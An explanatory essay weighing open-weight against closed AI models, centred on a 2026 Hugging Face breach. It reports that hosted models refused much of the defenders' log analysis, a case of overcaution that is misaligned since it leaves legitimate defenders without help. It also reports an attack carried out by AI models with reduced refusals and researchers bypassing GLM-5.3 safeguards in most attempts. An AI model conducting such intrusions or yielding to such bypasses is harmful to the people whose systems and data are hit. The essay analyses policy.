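Hugging Face's own AI-based monitoring detected the attack. Its staff then had to work out what the attacker had done from a log of more than 17,000 actions. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first sent the log to leading closed models. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Forlini reports that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused "a large part of that work". Anthropic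 had put a stricter classifier on Fable 5 two weeks earlier, which may have contributed to Fable's refusals but would not explain Opus's.

The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they ran on their own machines. It helped them finish an analysis in hours instead of the usual days, and the stolen passwords in the log never left the company.

GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face understand which credentials the intruder had touched and which of its actions were decoys. That matters a great deal during an incident, because a company that does not know what an intruder has taken cannot be sure it has locked the intruder out. But GLM-5.2 did not stop the attack, though some retellings imply it did, and another open-weight model might have provided the same help if Z.ai had not published GLM-5.2 a month earlier.

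Hugging Face advised other companies to choose and test a model they can run themselves before they need it, and wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, went further when he told Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, that open models let his team work "without asking anyone's permission". The refusals did happen, though Delangue's business depends on open models.

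Closed developers can reduce the problem by giving verified defenders access with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* admits that the company's safeguards "can also block legitimate defensive work", and OpenAI offers approved organisations a version without them. After the break-in, OpenAI added Hugging Face to its trusted-defender programme. This works for a company that applied before it was attacked, that OpenAI trusts, and that is willing to send OpenAI its logs. In July, one company offering such access had also unknowingly launched the attack.

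The break-in supports the cautious side too. OpenAI's models carried it out with their refusals reduced, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can reduce its refusals too. OpenAI could respond by deactivating the prototype, encrypting it and restricting access to it, but nobody could do that to a model whose weights had been published.

### The case for openness

Andrew Ng, who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI, saw the July events as a reversal of the usual story about open and closed models. He wrote in *When Guardrails Go Wrong* that a closed model had attacked, other closed models had refused to help the victim, and an open one had assisted the defence. He argues that openness "casts sunlight on technology" and makes it safer, because more people can examine it. He suspects that some companies warning about open weights mainly want to hamper competitors.

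Ng accepts that models should refuse some requests, such as those for detailed instructions to hurt people. But he would rather promote responsible use than try to make the models themselves safe, and compares them to hammers, whose effects depend more on the user than on the maker. The comparison is fair for the great majority of users, but less so for the few who want to do harm, because a model could help one person search thousands of targets for weaknesses overnight, which a hammer can't do.

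Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, calls irreversibility the strongest argument for restricting a release, but he still thinks governments should rarely block one. In *Responsibility follows control*, he proposes that they do so only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than it already is with closed models and other tools, and that blocking it would reduce that danger rather than shift access to another country. By catastrophic he means mass deaths or something comparable, and he excludes fraud and ordinary abuse.

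As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met this standard, though he expected one eventually would. For models below it, he would regulate each party for what it controls, much as governments set safety standards for cars, test drivers, and license the bars that serve those drivers alcohol. Developers would be responsible for testing, hosts for the integrity of files, product companies for what their products are allowed to do, and users for deliberate misuse.

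This division works well when different parties fill these roles. A bank that builds an assistant on GLM-5.3 can stop it from deleting records. But a criminal who downloads the weights is both the product builder and the user, and can grant the model whatever permissions he likes. In that case, no law-abiding party makes any decision after the developer publishes the weights.

Buytaert's first condition is about marginal risk, and his second is close to asking whether q is high. Marginal risk is a strong argument for openness when people can already do the same thing with tools they have, because forbidding one more tool then hurts its honest users a lot and protects nobody. The argument depends heavily on what one compares the new model with, as GLM-5.3 shows.

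In July, British and American testers found that Kimi K3, then a leading open-weight model, could not use any of 41 known flaws to make Chrome's V8 engine run code of an attacker's choice. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, succeeded with 20 on average. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* took Kimi K3's failure as a sign that the alarm about open weights might exceed the threat. But GLM-5.3 then succeeded with seven of the 41 in a Japanese test. Kimi K3's poor result therefore makes GLM-5.3's marginal risk look larger, because GLM-5.3 gave attackers something that earlier open-weight models had not. The only new thing it offered over closed models was that anybody could have it.

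Closed models belong in the comparison only as far as attackers can use them for the same purpose. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but the same techniques failed against the protected models of their employer, Anthropic. More elaborate attacks might have done better, as Amazon's researchers did against Fable 5. Some criminals also use illicitly resold access. Attackers can therefore make some use of closed models, but probably with more effort or money and a greater risk of losing access.

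Another argument for openness is that whoever withdraws a closed model may be wrong to do so, even though being able to withdraw it is an advantage in the example. The June order against Anthropic, for instance, cut off even Americans' access to Fable 5, although it did not cover them. Buytaert does not want organisations to depend on a few providers for infrastructure they can't inspect, and a model's refusal to help during a break-in is a smaller version of the same problem.

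In the example, suppose there is a chance s that someone wrongly withdraws a safe closed model after the first period. The value of a revocable release then falls from 19 to 19 minus 9s. Even if wrongful withdrawal were certain, the release would be worth 10, twice as much as irrevocable publication. With these numbers, lost use alone doesn't justify open weights. The objection has to rest on benefits that only open weights provide, such as private use and independent research, or on the danger of letting a few companies and officials decide what everyone else may do with AI. That danger is probably more important, and it is very hard to express as a number.

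### Which disagreements are about facts?

Better evidence would narrow several of these disputes, which depend partly on factual questions such as how likely a given model is to be dangerous and how likely a rival is to publish its equal soon. Ng and Brockman disagree partly about whether capable open weights help attackers more than defenders. Investigators could learn a lot about that by recording which models attackers and victims used in each incident, although attackers have strong reasons to hide theirs. A government could study the next delayed release to learn whether defenders would use a three-month delay to repair anything.

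The burden of proof is harder to settle this way. In the example, the model is safe nine times out of ten, so there is no clear evidence of danger when the developer has to decide. Under Buytaert's test, the developer could publish. Özcan and colleagues would have the developer wait, because there is no good evidence of safety either. Both could accept every number in the table and still disagree. Buytaert might reply that a power to block models on a 10% suspicion would soon block many harmless ones, and that governments seldom give up such powers. That reply would be partly a prediction about governments, but it would also reflect how much he minds a wrongful ban compared with a preventable attack.

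How serious a harm must be to stop a release is also a question of values. Buytaert leaves out fraud and abuse because they fall short of catastrophe. A person whose classmates have made fake sexual images of her may not accept that her injury counts for less because such harm happens to people one at a time. The founders of a start-up that would lose a useful free model may disagree with her.

The example also adds up benefits and damage as if they fell on the same people. The developer and its users get most of the benefit of a release, but much of the damage falls on people who never chose to use the model, such as patients whose hospital records are stolen. People who think it wrong to impose such a risk without consent will want the benefits to far exceed the damage before a developer publishes, while those who think people should be free to share tools unless there is a compelling reason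 to stop them will accept more risk.

The two sides agree more than their rhetoric suggests. More than 230 companies and organisations signed a letter defending open weights in 2026, and critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban. Buytaert reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this, called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and asked for mandatory safety tests of sufficiently capable models, open or closed. Buytaert expects some regulation and thinks it will be needed. Both sides could probably agree to publish most of the models on Hugging Face and to withhold any that reliably helped people make a pandemic virus. They disagree about models like GLM-5.3, which can do real damage as well as good, and which somebody else might publish in a few months anyway.
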